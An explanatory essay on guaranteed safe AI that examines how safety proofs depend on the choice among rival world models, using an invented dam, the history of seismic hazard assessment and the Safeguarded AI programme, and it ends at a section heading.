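# Whose world model counts when an AI system is proven safe

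## How a safety proof depends on a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers must supply a mathematical guarantee that their system stays within an agreed level of risk. The guarantee may be a formal proof that the system never breaks a stated rule, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the definition. Its seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

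Dissatisfaction with testing motivates safety proofs. A test can expose a fault, but a run of clean tests gives little evidence about untested conditions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as the roads stay as they were. If other drivers become more aggressive around such cars, that estimate may no longer hold. A proof can cover every case, including those no tester would think of.

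A safety proof covers every case in its model of the world, but only those cases. To prove something about floods, infections or power cuts, someone must first describe mathematically how an AI system's actions could cause them. In many domains scientists have several such models, and a system can pass under one and fail under another. Someone then has to choose among the models, weight them or combine them, and the people who live with the system have a stake in that decision.

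### The three parts of a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions change its surroundings. The *specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and how likely a bad outcome is allowed to be. The *verifier* checks that the system meets the specification in the world model.

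The specification should express the risks that a society is willing to accept, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, such as a proof certificate that outsiders can check or a bound on a probability. The world model must cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of caution.

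An appendix to the paper formalizes this. A policy π is the rule by which the AI picks its actions. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an accident within a year. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Because the number depends on the world model as well as the policy, changing the world model can change the verdict even if the policy stays the same.

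Some useful properties can be proven without a world model. For example, engineers can try to prove that tiny changes to a picture never change the label an image classifier gives it, a property known as adversarial robustness. This property concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. Dalrymple (2024) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, that proofs about inputs and outputs cover some nontrivial properties, but not any physical kind of safety. Because harm happens outside the computer, a proof that opening a gate will not flood a street must start from someone's written description of how water gets from the gate to the street.

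A safety proof leaves out whatever its world model leaves out. A proof about software, for example, can be correct without covering the hardware that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by tampering with the hardware's physical properties.

### An invented reservoir

In an invented example, an AI system controls the gates of a dam above a town. The specification limits the probability of an uncontrolled overflow to 0.001 a year, or about one overflow in a thousand years. The verifier computes the risk under each of three flood models for the river. The figures in the second-to-last column are calculated as if the years were independent.

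| Flood model | Probability of overflow in a year | Roughly once in | Chance of at least one overflow in 50 years | Limit of 0.001 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0002 | 5,000 years | 1% | met |
| B | 0.0008 | 1,250 years | 4% | met |
| C | 0.005 | 200 years | 22% | not met |

All three proofs are correct. They do not contradict one another, because each result holds only if the river behaves as its model assumes. Under model A, for example, the yearly risk is 0.0002. The controller is the same in every row. The town needs to know which model describes its river, and checking the proofs again or buying a better verifier would not tell it.

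A, B and C are rival models of the same system, and they give different results when checked against the specification. The system passes under A and B but fails under C. In this example, A and B were developed from the same computer code, so a mistake in the shared part would affect both. The second pass is therefore weaker evidence than a pass under an independently developed model would be.

### Six levels, from no model to every possible world

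World models differ in how much anyone can know about them. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the options into six levels by how much safety each would give if it worked. The right-hand column applies each level to the invented dam.

| Level | World model | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design | Engineers train the controller on old river records and hope the future resembles them |
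| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network imitates the river, and nobody can read how |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made ones | Software proposes many explicit models of the river, and hydrologists check that the published ones rank high enough |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hydrologists go through every equation |
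| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The flood model comes with a proof that ties it to physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | The limit must hold for any river whatever |

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and Level 5 has none because the proof makes no assumptions about the world. Level 5 would end all argument over models, but few claims about physical outcomes can be proven at that level. The reservoir controller can't be proven safe there, because some possible world has more rain than any dam can hold. The paper allows a single system to mix levels, with Level 5 for its sensors, say, and much weaker models for its dealings with people.

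Level 4 looks more promising for a river, since nobody disputes the physics of water. A sound abstraction is a simplified description that still allows everything the full physics allows, so the simplification cannot leave out a danger. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate within certain domains, which would make a proof at this level very strong. They also admit that the computation would be immense and that physical laws alone are not enough. Whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that no one can deduce from physics. Similarly, fluid mechanics does not determine how much rain will fall on the hills next spring, or how wet the soil will be when it falls. Hydrologists have to infer that from data, and they can infer different things from the same data.

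In practice, then, safety proofs depend largely on world models at Levels 1 to 3. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft and some self-driving cars, because they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for an AI system that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. For such systems, machines would have to write or learn the models.

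A learned simulator may predict very well and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors in observation, memory, dynamics or planning can lead to unsafe decisions and persist through later updates. Explicit causal models are easier to inspect but hard to produce. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they are still hard to build.

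An expert audit, as at Level 3, helps more with mistakes than with disagreement. Competent auditors might approve A, B and C, since each is defensible as hydrology. The definition of a guaranteed safe system allows for this by permitting a single world model, a set of them or a distribution over them, but it does not specify which of the three to use or which models to include.

### Two ways of not knowing

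A distribution represents probabilistic, or Bayesian, uncertainty, where people can put a probability on each possibility and revise it as evidence comes in. A set represents Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where people can list the possibilities but have no defensible probabilities for them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both, and call this a key challenge.

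The Bayesian route computes P(*T* | *D*), the probability of each theory *T* given data *D*. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, though approximate methods exist. The approach works well when the data separate the theories, but data on rare disasters may not. Suppose the dam has run for sixty years under the same gate rules without an overflow. The chance of such a record is 0.9998⁶⁰, or about 99%, if model A is right, and 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%, if model C is right. Someone who began with even odds between A and C should now give C a probability of about 43%, only seven points lower than before. Rainfall and river-level records would add information, but the models would still have to extrapolate from ordinary floods to extreme ones.

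*Nondeterminism*, a term from computer science, is the tool for Knightian uncertainty. A nondeterministic model specifies a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for each. Suppose a power station upstream of the reservoir can release water whenever its operator likes. A probabilistic model would need a probability for every release schedule. A nondeterministic model includes every schedule that the turbines permit, and the controller has to meet the specification under all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment especially for human behaviour, because it may be impossible to build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate.

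This is why the formal definition has a world model return a *set* of distributions. A set with one member gives an ordinary probabilistic model, but if there are more, the verifier's answer can be a range. If the three flood models are treated as such a set, the yearly risk at the dam ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005, which includes the legal limit. Whether the AI may run then depends on a further rule. Requiring it to pass in every model is the cautious choice, but that requirement is disputed.

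### What it costs to be slightly wrong

One objection is that the world may be too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, in part, that a model can include an estimate of its own error, and the guarantee can be weakened to match. A footnote gives a simplified bound. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *e* per step, and a proof shows that the system meets the specification in the model over *n* steps, then the system meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

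The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − *e*. If it is right there, it is also right at the second step with probability at least 1 − *e*. It is therefore right at both steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)², and at all *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The proof applies as long as the model is right. The bound counts any model error as a safety failure, even though many errors would do no harm.

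If the reservoir controller adjusts its gates once an hour, it takes 8,760 steps a year. With an error rate of one in a million per step, the probability that the model fails at some point in the year is up to 1 − 0.999999^8,760, or about 0.0087. That is almost nine times the whole allowance of 0.001. The allowance also has to cover overflows that happen while the model is right. In model A that risk is 0.0002, which leaves 0.0008 for model error, so *e* must be no more than about one in eleven million.

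Nobody can get such a figure by counting a flood model's mistakes, because eleven million hours is about 1,250 years. The mistakes are also not spread evenly over time. A model can be right in every ordinary week and wrong in the one storm that matters, and A and C might issue nearly the same forecasts for decades. A hydrologist who trusts A will put *e* very low for A, while a colleague who trusts C will say that A fails in the storms that matter. The bound turns a value of *e* into a guarantee, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about what that value is.

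Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the objection. One is that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a fair argument that such models can exist, but it gives much less help to a regulator who has to recognise the accurate one among three candidates. It also doesn't address the fact that proving safety is harder than planning, because a proof has to cover every path and a plan needs to work along only one.

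Their stronger reply is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can challenge them. An operator who only tests the dam controller also relies on assumptions about future floods, but doesn't write them down.

### Proofs have become cheap

In 2024 the verifier also looked like a serious obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees required highly specialised labour even for relatively simple properties of software. They hoped AI would take over much of that labour, and it has since done so.

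On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and is too long for any human to referee by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. One of those programs accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to logs in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

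The certification rested on four criteria. Machines can check three of them: that the code compiles, that it proves the intended statement and not one that merely looks like it, and that the proof is valid. The fourth is that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on people to check that. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, urges the same care with AI-written proofs in general. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, around 45% of them with some Lean code, and in many cases nobody had yet run the necessary tests systematically.

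Vetting the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was manageable because it is short and purely mathematical, and number theorists agree on what it means. A safety theorem about a dam is harder to vet because its statement includes a flood model. An AI could prove one theorem for each of the flood models A, B and C, and every proof checker could accept all three.

Faster proofs add a problem, because a developer who can get them quickly can try many world models and publish the one in which the system passes. When a proof took a team of specialists months, a developer would pick one model and keep it. People who receive the guarantee now need to know how the developer chose the model and what results the others gave.

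### The Safeguarded AI programme

The same shift occurred in *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme created to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, backs it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, designed the programme and became its first director.

Dalrymple's original thesis, first published in February 2024, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could handle. Dalrymple called the mathematical models a root of trust for the certification, so he wanted teams of humans to audit them. He also wanted early applications to be "known in principle", meaning that their main difficulty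 should not be a lack of solid scientific consensus and their behaviour should not depend on tiny differences in starting conditions. That was sensible for a demonstration and avoided most cases in which respectable models disagree. But his list of areas under consideration included infectious disease and climate prediction, where such models often disagree.

The plan then changed, mainly because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. He stopped the machine-learning strand just before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that he now expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the capabilities the strand was meant to build. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it into mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications, in which software runs physical equipment, and turned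 to cybersecurity, where it now funds eight projects with £22 million. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who remains as technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

In May 2026, Ammann wrote that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also writes that as machines take over finding and checking proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and humans must examine those. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, run-time checks of whether observations still fit the model, and research into how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme's theory teams work on languages that can represent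 different sources of uncertainty.

Cybersecurity is a comparatively easy case because experts agree on how a processor works, even if they may disagree about what an attacker can do. For a program that translates code from one language to another, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a world model consisting of constraints on the inputs and a list of what an attacker can and cannot do.

Climate, epidemics, ecology and the economy are harder, and Ammann treats scientific modelling as a further frontier. The evidence there is mixed and the causal structure uncertain, so she suggests that verification may have to shift its target "from correctness to consistency". This seems to mean that a verifier would check that a model's parts fit together and fit the evidence, without certifying that the model is true, so flood models A, B and C could all pass.

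## Collecting the rival models and deciding which are credible

With equal weights, flood models A, B and C give the dam an average overflow risk of 0.002 a year, twice the limit. If someone removes model C, the average of A and B is 0.0005, half the limit, and the AI controller passes. Whoever draws up the list therefore decides the result, even though the proofs and the river haven't changed. The controller can also pass with C on the list if C gets little weight. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, the controller fails only when C has more than a ninth of the total.

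The *credible set* is the group of rival models that pass screening and that the decision must take into account. Collecting candidates is mostly routine work. Organisers can search the literature, ask modelling groups what they run, and ask each group which competing model it finds hardest to dismiss. Rejecting candidates is harder, because the people best able to judge a model have often built it or its competitor. Specialists in earthquake hazards at nuclear plants have faced this problem since the early 1980s, and their written procedure is the most complete precedent.

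### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, but one struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886. In 1982 the US Geological Survey urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to assess how likely large earthquakes were along the eastern seaboard. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for a study and recommended that the power industry run its own, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did. Both studies estimated how often shaking of a given strength would hit each plant.

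Livermore asked eleven experts to divide the region into zones and to estimate how often earthquakes of each size occur in each zone. Five other experts supplied models of how shaking fades with distance, and the laboratory combined every pairing of the two groups' models. EPRI put its earth scientists into six teams and let its own analysts choose and weight three models of ground shaking.

Both studies came out in 1989. Their median estimates broadly agreed, but *Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997) reports that the means at several sites differed by a factor of a hundred or more. Experts within each study also differed significantly, according to later NRC guidance. The computer programs gave similar results when given the same inputs, so they did not cause the disagreement.

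A few very high estimates can raise the mean a lot while barely changing the median. Livermore's calculation for Savannah River, a government nuclear site in South Carolina, contained 2,750 hazard curves, each from one combination of assumptions. The highest curve alone contributed 13% of the mean. It implied a 1-in-7.6 chance each year of shaking above a quarter of the force of gravity, which is very hard to reconcile with the region's history. The top 21 curves, fewer than 1% of the total, contributed about half the mean.

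Some of this is due to individual experts. Livermore's results were extremely sensitive to the input of one of its five ground-motion experts, particularly at rock sites. A 1992 US Department of Energy (DOE) standard also notes that Livermore used more ground-motion models than EPRI, and that they reflected a wider range of opinion.

But one expert does not explain the whole gap. Livermore went back to its experts in 1992 and 1993, and *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, by Sobel, describes what went wrong the first time. Seismologists summarise earthquake rates with the formula log *N* = *a* − *bm*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes expected at magnitude *m*. In the 1980s Livermore had used questionnaires to collect each expert's values for *a* and *b* and the uncertainty in each. But *a* and *b* are linked. If the records fix the rate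 at magnitude 4, an expert who lowers *b* by 0.2 must also lower *a* by 0.8 to still match the records. A computer that varies *a* and *b* separately will sometimes pair a high *a* with a low *b* and produce far more great earthquakes than any expert predicted.

In the second round, Livermore interviewed the experts in person, showed them the curves their old answers implied, and asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two chosen magnitudes. Their preferred values hardly changed, but their uncertainty shrank in every case. At shaking of 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, the full revision cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30. The new earthquake rates alone accounted for a factor of about 5, and the new ground-motion inputs for anything from no change to a factor of 10, depending on the site.

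Individual experts greatly affected the results at some sites, but a badly posed question to all eleven seismicity experts harmed the results at every site. This is relevant when deciding whether to remove a panel member for giving an unusual answer.

### The 1997 procedure

The NRC, the DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Some of those involved wanted the committee to find out which study was right, but its seven members decided to write a better procedure instead. They published it in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). Their main conclusion was that hazard studies disagree more because of how people run them than because of the earth science.

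The procedure aims to represent the "center, body, and range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would hold if they all did the study, rather than to find the one correct model. These terms mean, roughly, the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and how far from it a defensible view can lie. The committee thought experts were unlikely to agree on a single model and warned against forcing them to. In its own workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but when they spread weights over all the models instead, their weights were very similar.

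The procedure separates several roles, even when one person fills more than one. A *proponent* argues for a particular model. An *evaluator* weighs all the models, including their own, and says how credible each is. A *resource expert* knows a particular data set, such as the data on faults near the site. An *integrator* combines all this into one weighted assessment and must be willing to take responsibility for it, so nobody can average other people's numbers and disclaim the result. *Peer reviewers* check both the science and the process. Budnitz and colleagues want them involved early, while mistakes are still easy to fix, and accept that this makes the reviewers somewhat less independent.

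The effort to spend on a question depends on how contentious it is and how much it affects the result. The procedure has four levels, applied here to the dam.

| Level | What the integrator does | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviews the literature and weights the models | One hydrologist works from published papers |
| 2 | Also contacts proponents and resource experts | The hydrologist rings the developers of A, B and C |
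| 3 | Also brings them together to debate | The developers question one another at a workshop |
| 4 | Runs a panel of evaluators and combines their judgements | Several hydrologists each weight all three models |

The levels can differ between issues within a study. A sponsor might pay for workshops on extreme rainfall but look up the height of the dam wall. The most elaborate studies can cost a million dollars or more.

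At Level 4 each panel member first gives their own evaluation, then estimates what the whole community of specialists would conclude from the same information. The second answer helps the integrator deal with outliers. Budnitz and colleagues define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation is far from everyone else's and who has support from neither the integrator nor the rest of the panel that data or reasoning backs it. In one earlier study an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout the northwestern United States. Equal weights on a panel of five would give that opinion a fifth of the total, but Budnitz and colleagues say it should get about a hundredth if only one specialist in a hundred would hold it.

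That correction can change whether the system passes. In the dam example, if C gets a fifth of the weight and A and B share the rest, the average risk is 0.0014 and the system fails. If C gets a hundredth, the average risk is 0.00055 and the system passes.

### Logic trees

Hazard analysts usually arrange the surviving models in a *logic tree*. Each fork is a question on which experts disagree, and each branch is an answer with a weight. The weights at a fork add up to one. A path from the trunk to a branch tip is a complete model, and its weight is the product of the weights along it.

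Suppose the three flood models differ on two questions. One is whether a storm can stall over the hills for days, which the hydrologists give a weight of 0.3. The other is whether the soil is already soaked when the rain arrives, which they give 0.4.

| Can storms stall? | Is the soil soaked? | Weight | Model | Yearly overflow risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (0.7) | No (0.6) | 0.42 | A | 0.0002 |
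| No (0.7) | Yes (0.4) | 0.28 | B | 0.0008 |
| Yes (0.3) | No (0.6) | 0.18 | none | unknown |
| Yes (0.3) | Yes (0.4) | 0.12 | C | 0.005 |

The tree shows that nobody has built a model with stalled storms over dry ground, which a plain list of the three existing models would not show. The other three paths together contribute 0.000908, just under the limit of 0.001, so the system passes only if the missing model gives a risk of about 0.0005 or less.

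The tree also separates two kinds of uncertainty. The forks hold *epistemic* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. The last column holds *aleatory* uncertainty, the randomness that remains even if a model is right. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a US National Academies review panel noted that much, if not most, of the work in a SSHAC study would go into handling uncertainty.

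In 2012 the NRC published a companion volume that drew on fifteen years of studies. By then the stated target had become the center, body and range of *technically defensible* interpretations. The change matters because the old wording made it easy to treat the job as an opinion poll of seismologists. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) is the next edition of the guidance. NRC staff themselves took part in a Level 2 study as recently as 2021.

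### Objections to the procedure

Some engineers distrust pooling experts' opinions. In *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, a lecture from before the committee reported, Krinitzsky reviewed several surveys of experts. In one, seven leading specialists received the same safety reports on eleven nuclear sites, and at ten of the sites their estimates of peak shaking differed by a factor of 8 to 10. In his own survey, respondents estimated the shaking that a distant major earthquake would cause at an unnamed site. The site was Sardis Dam in Mississippi, an area that had been strongly shaken by the New Madrid earthquakes of 1811–12. Three respondents gave values at or below the threshold at which people feel shaking. They had used formulas for the western United States, where shaking fades with distance at a very different rate. Krinitzsky's remedy was to have one competent person learn the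 subject and take responsibility for the answer.

The 1997 procedure partly answers his criticism. It requires a responsible integrator and uses a panel only at Level 4. Its workshops would probably also have caught the people using western formulas, since a colleague would have asked where the numbers came from. The National Academies panel thought the committee's most important message was that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation improve the result. That is sensible, but it means the outcome depends on the skill of whoever runs the meetings.

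A sharper dispute followed PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Switzerland's nuclear plants. In 2005 Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in an engineering journal that the procedure had accumulated uncertainty and produced hazard estimates too high to fit the country's earthquake record. Roger Musson and other scientists from the study replied that he had misunderstood probabilistic hazard analysis. It is hard to settle an argument about shaking expected once in ten thousand years with records covering a few centuries, just as sixty quiet years at the dam aren't enough to distinguish A from C.

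The treatment of outliers also has a weakness, because the integrator and the rest of the panel, who by definition disagree with an outlier, judge whether the outlier's reasoning is sound. It helps that the committee wants outliers to have every opportunity to defend their position, but a lone expert who has noticed something new would also begin with one supporter in a hundred.

Budnitz and colleagues advise against spending effort on reducing the weight of an expert whose hazard estimate is below average, because it will barely change the mean. The arithmetic is sound, but the effect is that reassuring models mostly escape the scrutiny applied to alarming ones. A regulator who copies the procedure for AI systems should ask for the same evidence for both.

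Livermore and EPRI had largely agreed on the median, which is less affected by outliers, but their agreement did not keep it from changing. The NRC had set a benchmark for new plants at a median probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, based on the chance that shaking would exceed the design level at 29 existing sites. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, preliminary work in 2004 raised that figure to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because of newer models of ground motion. The committee had hoped that results would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information arrived, as it did in this case.

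### Models that do not compete

Every model on the list so far was built to answer the same question, but many models of the same river were built for other purposes. The water company may have a model D that predicts monthly inflows so that managers can plan for drought. Because D averages over each month, it misses the single afternoon of extreme inflow that could overflow the dam, and its estimate of the overflow risk would be close to zero. D may be excellent for planning for drought, but an organiser who added four models like it to the list and averaged all seven would get a risk of 0.00086, which is low enough to pass.

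In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker argues that modellers should assess whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, not how closely it resembles reality overall. Adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on the system the model represents. A crude flood model that runs in a minute may be adequate for an evacuation, while a far more realistic one that needs a week is useless. So before anyone weights a model, they should ask whether it is adequate for estimating the quantity that the specification limits.

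Scientists often keep several models for good reasons. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model of a population can maximize generality, realism and precision at once, so biologists need different models for different jobs. Physicists' models of the atomic nucleus are a more extreme case. The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid and helps to explain fission. The shell model puts its particles into separate quantum orbits and explains why certain numbers of them are unusually stable. These assumptions contradict each other, and the philosopher Margaret Morrison (2011) regards this as a real problem for anyone who wants to know what a nucleus is like. Still, nobody would weight the two models equally and average them, because the average would describe nothing.

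A model can also be credible in one range of conditions and useless in another. Budnitz and colleagues strongly discourage giving a ground-motion model the same weight at every magnitude and distance without a scientific reason. Model A might likewise deserve most of the weight for ordinary winter floods and very little for a storm that stalls.

Rival models sometimes lead to the same conclusion about safety. In 1977 the NRC shut down a test reactor at Vallecitos in California after a geologist mapped a fault about 200 feet away. The owner's consultants said the feature was only an old landslide. Krinitzsky describes five years of bitter argument, which ended when one of the consultants testified that no ground movement there could break the five-foot concrete slab under the reactor. Engineers had already learned this from a 1972 earthquake in Nicaragua. The NRC let the reactor restart, but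 by then the market for its products had gone. If someone had asked at the start whether either theory implied that the reactor would break, the geologists could have gone on disagreeing without keeping it shut.

### Models nobody has built

Even careful screening can leave out the right model, because that model may not exist yet. *Escape from Model-Land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the place where a model's assumptions all hold, and describes two ways out. When forecasts can be checked often, as with tomorrow's weather, modellers can keep comparing them with what happens. When forecasts concern conditions outside past experience, modellers need expert judgement about how far the model's results apply to the real world. A safety proof is always a result in model-land, because it is derived from a model's assumptions. Modellers can check a river model against daily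 levels for ordinary flows, but for a thousand-year flood they have to rely on expert judgement.

In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue that a nearly correct model need not give nearly correct probabilities. They are concerned with *structural error*, a fault in a model's equations or scope that no setting of its parameters can repair. In their example, a model predicts the density of fish in a pond, *x*, as a fraction of the maximum. Each step replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The real pond follows the same rule minus a correction of 0.08*u*(1 − 4*u*), where *u* = *x*(1 − *x*). The correction is never larger than 0.005.

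Suppose an observer knows that the density starts at 0.3, give or take 0.0001. The model carries that uncertainty forward, as a good probabilistic forecast should, and after eight steps predicts a density between 0.42 and 0.48. The density in the real pond is then between 0.32 and 0.37. The ranges do not overlap, so the forecast gives zero probability to every density that can actually occur. Measuring the starting density more precisely would narrow the forecast range, but the forecast would still be wrong. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even a slight structural error can make a nonlinear model's probabilities unfit for practical decisions. Supporters of this view call it the hawkmoth effect, after the better-known butterfly effect, in which small errors in the starting conditions grow.

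Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019). They accept that such cases exist and ask how common they are. Frigg and colleagues had relied on mathematical results about structural stability. A system lacks structural stability if *some* arbitrarily small change to its equations alters the overall pattern of its behaviour. Instability of this kind does not show whether a typical small change would have that effect, how soon it would appear, or whether it would be big enough to matter. Frigg and Smith answered in 2022 that these criticisms fail.

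The pond example shows that the danger is real, but Nabergall and colleagues seem right that it doesn't show how often the danger arises. A regulator can leave that general question open and ask about the model at hand. The developer can make small changes to the equations of A, B and C, rerun the verifier and report how much the risk changes. This is practical because the proofs take little compute. If a plausible change to the runoff equation raises B's risk from 0.0008 to 0.003, B's pass was very weak evidence of safety. If the result hardly moves under hundreds of changes, that is decent evidence against a hawkmoth effect, but only for the kinds of change that somebody thought to try.

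The organisers should also allow for the possibility that the correct model is not on their list. Suppose they give a 5% chance that the river follows none of the listed models, and assume that in this case the dam would overflow once in fifty years. That possibility alone adds 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the estimated yearly chance of overflow, which is the dam's entire allowance. Nobody can measure either number, but leaving the possibility out amounts to setting its probability to zero, which is harder to defend than 5%.

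### A library of models with its arguments attached

Before the *Safeguarded AI* programme, David Dalrymple had sketched a more ambitious plan called the Open Agency Architecture. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, written by Kolly and Segerie and proofread by Dalrymple, explains it. As in the later programme, AI models would help write the world model and humans would check it, in this case line by line. Because many sciences have competing theories, the result would be a collection of world models. Models at different scales would fit together, so a robot planning a chemistry experiment could use chemistry when an explosion was possible and ignore molecules the rest of the time.

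The filing system is the part most useful for screening. It would work like the software programmers use to track every change to their code, combined with Wikipedia's methods of review. It would record each edit, the discussion, and the approvals and disapprovals of *stakeholders*, the people and bodies with an interest in the outcome. Dalrymple wanted each change to be small enough for one expert in the subject to understand fully. At the dam, a newcomer could look up who had objected to model C, what they said, and whether anyone answered.

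The plan assumes that people can assemble a set of models large enough for reality to lie close to at least one of them. Dalrymple calls this the scientific sufficiency hypothesis, and he thought assembling the models would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. Kolly and Segerie are unsure that it is feasible, because it might require putting much of human knowledge into computable form. Dalrymple favoured a kind of mathematics that can reason about the worst case over a set of models. One of its developers said that only three people in the world fully understood it, and acknowledged that it does not account for possibilities nobody has thought of.

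Recording objections doesn't resolve them. Kolly and Segerie point out that the plan doesn't say who the stakeholders are or how much each should count. SSHAC is stronger here because its integrator has to reach a conclusion and defend it. The two approaches would combine well if a SSHAC-style integrator worked from a public record of every model and objection.

*Gaia Network*, a proposal that builds on Dalrymple's, would let rival models coexist like competing websites, with users picking whichever predicts best for them. This should work for tomorrow's river level, but it would help much less with the dam's overflow risk, because A and C can forecast equally well for decades.

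### Signs of bad screening

Someone who has to judge another body's list of models will rarely have time to repeat the work. These are reasons to send the list back:

- The organisers settled the list after they had seen which models the AI system passes under.
- Every rejected model would have failed the system, or the organisers never ran the rejected models to find out.
- The written reason for a rejection is that the model is extreme or that few people use it, with no fault named in its data or equations.
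- The developer of a rejected model had no chance to reply.
- Everyone who did the screening works for the applicant or built one of the surviving models.
- Several entries share most of their code but count as independent.
- An entry comes from a model built for another job, and nobody has shown that it can answer the specification's question.
- Experts supplied parameters on a form and never saw the risks that those parameters imply.
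- The list allows nothing for models that nobody has built, and nobody has tested how the results respond to small changes in the equations.
- No named person is prepared to defend the list in public.

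## Scoring experts against questions with known answers

The earthquake procedure relies on an integrator to judge which experts have reasoned well. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method that tests the experts instead. They answer the question that matters and also a set of *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight on the question that matters.

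Cooke called this the classical model. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists its main uses, including nuclear safety in Europe and the United States, food-borne disease for the World Health Organization, and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In each case, as at the dam, someone had to act before data could settle the matter.

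### From ten answers to a weight

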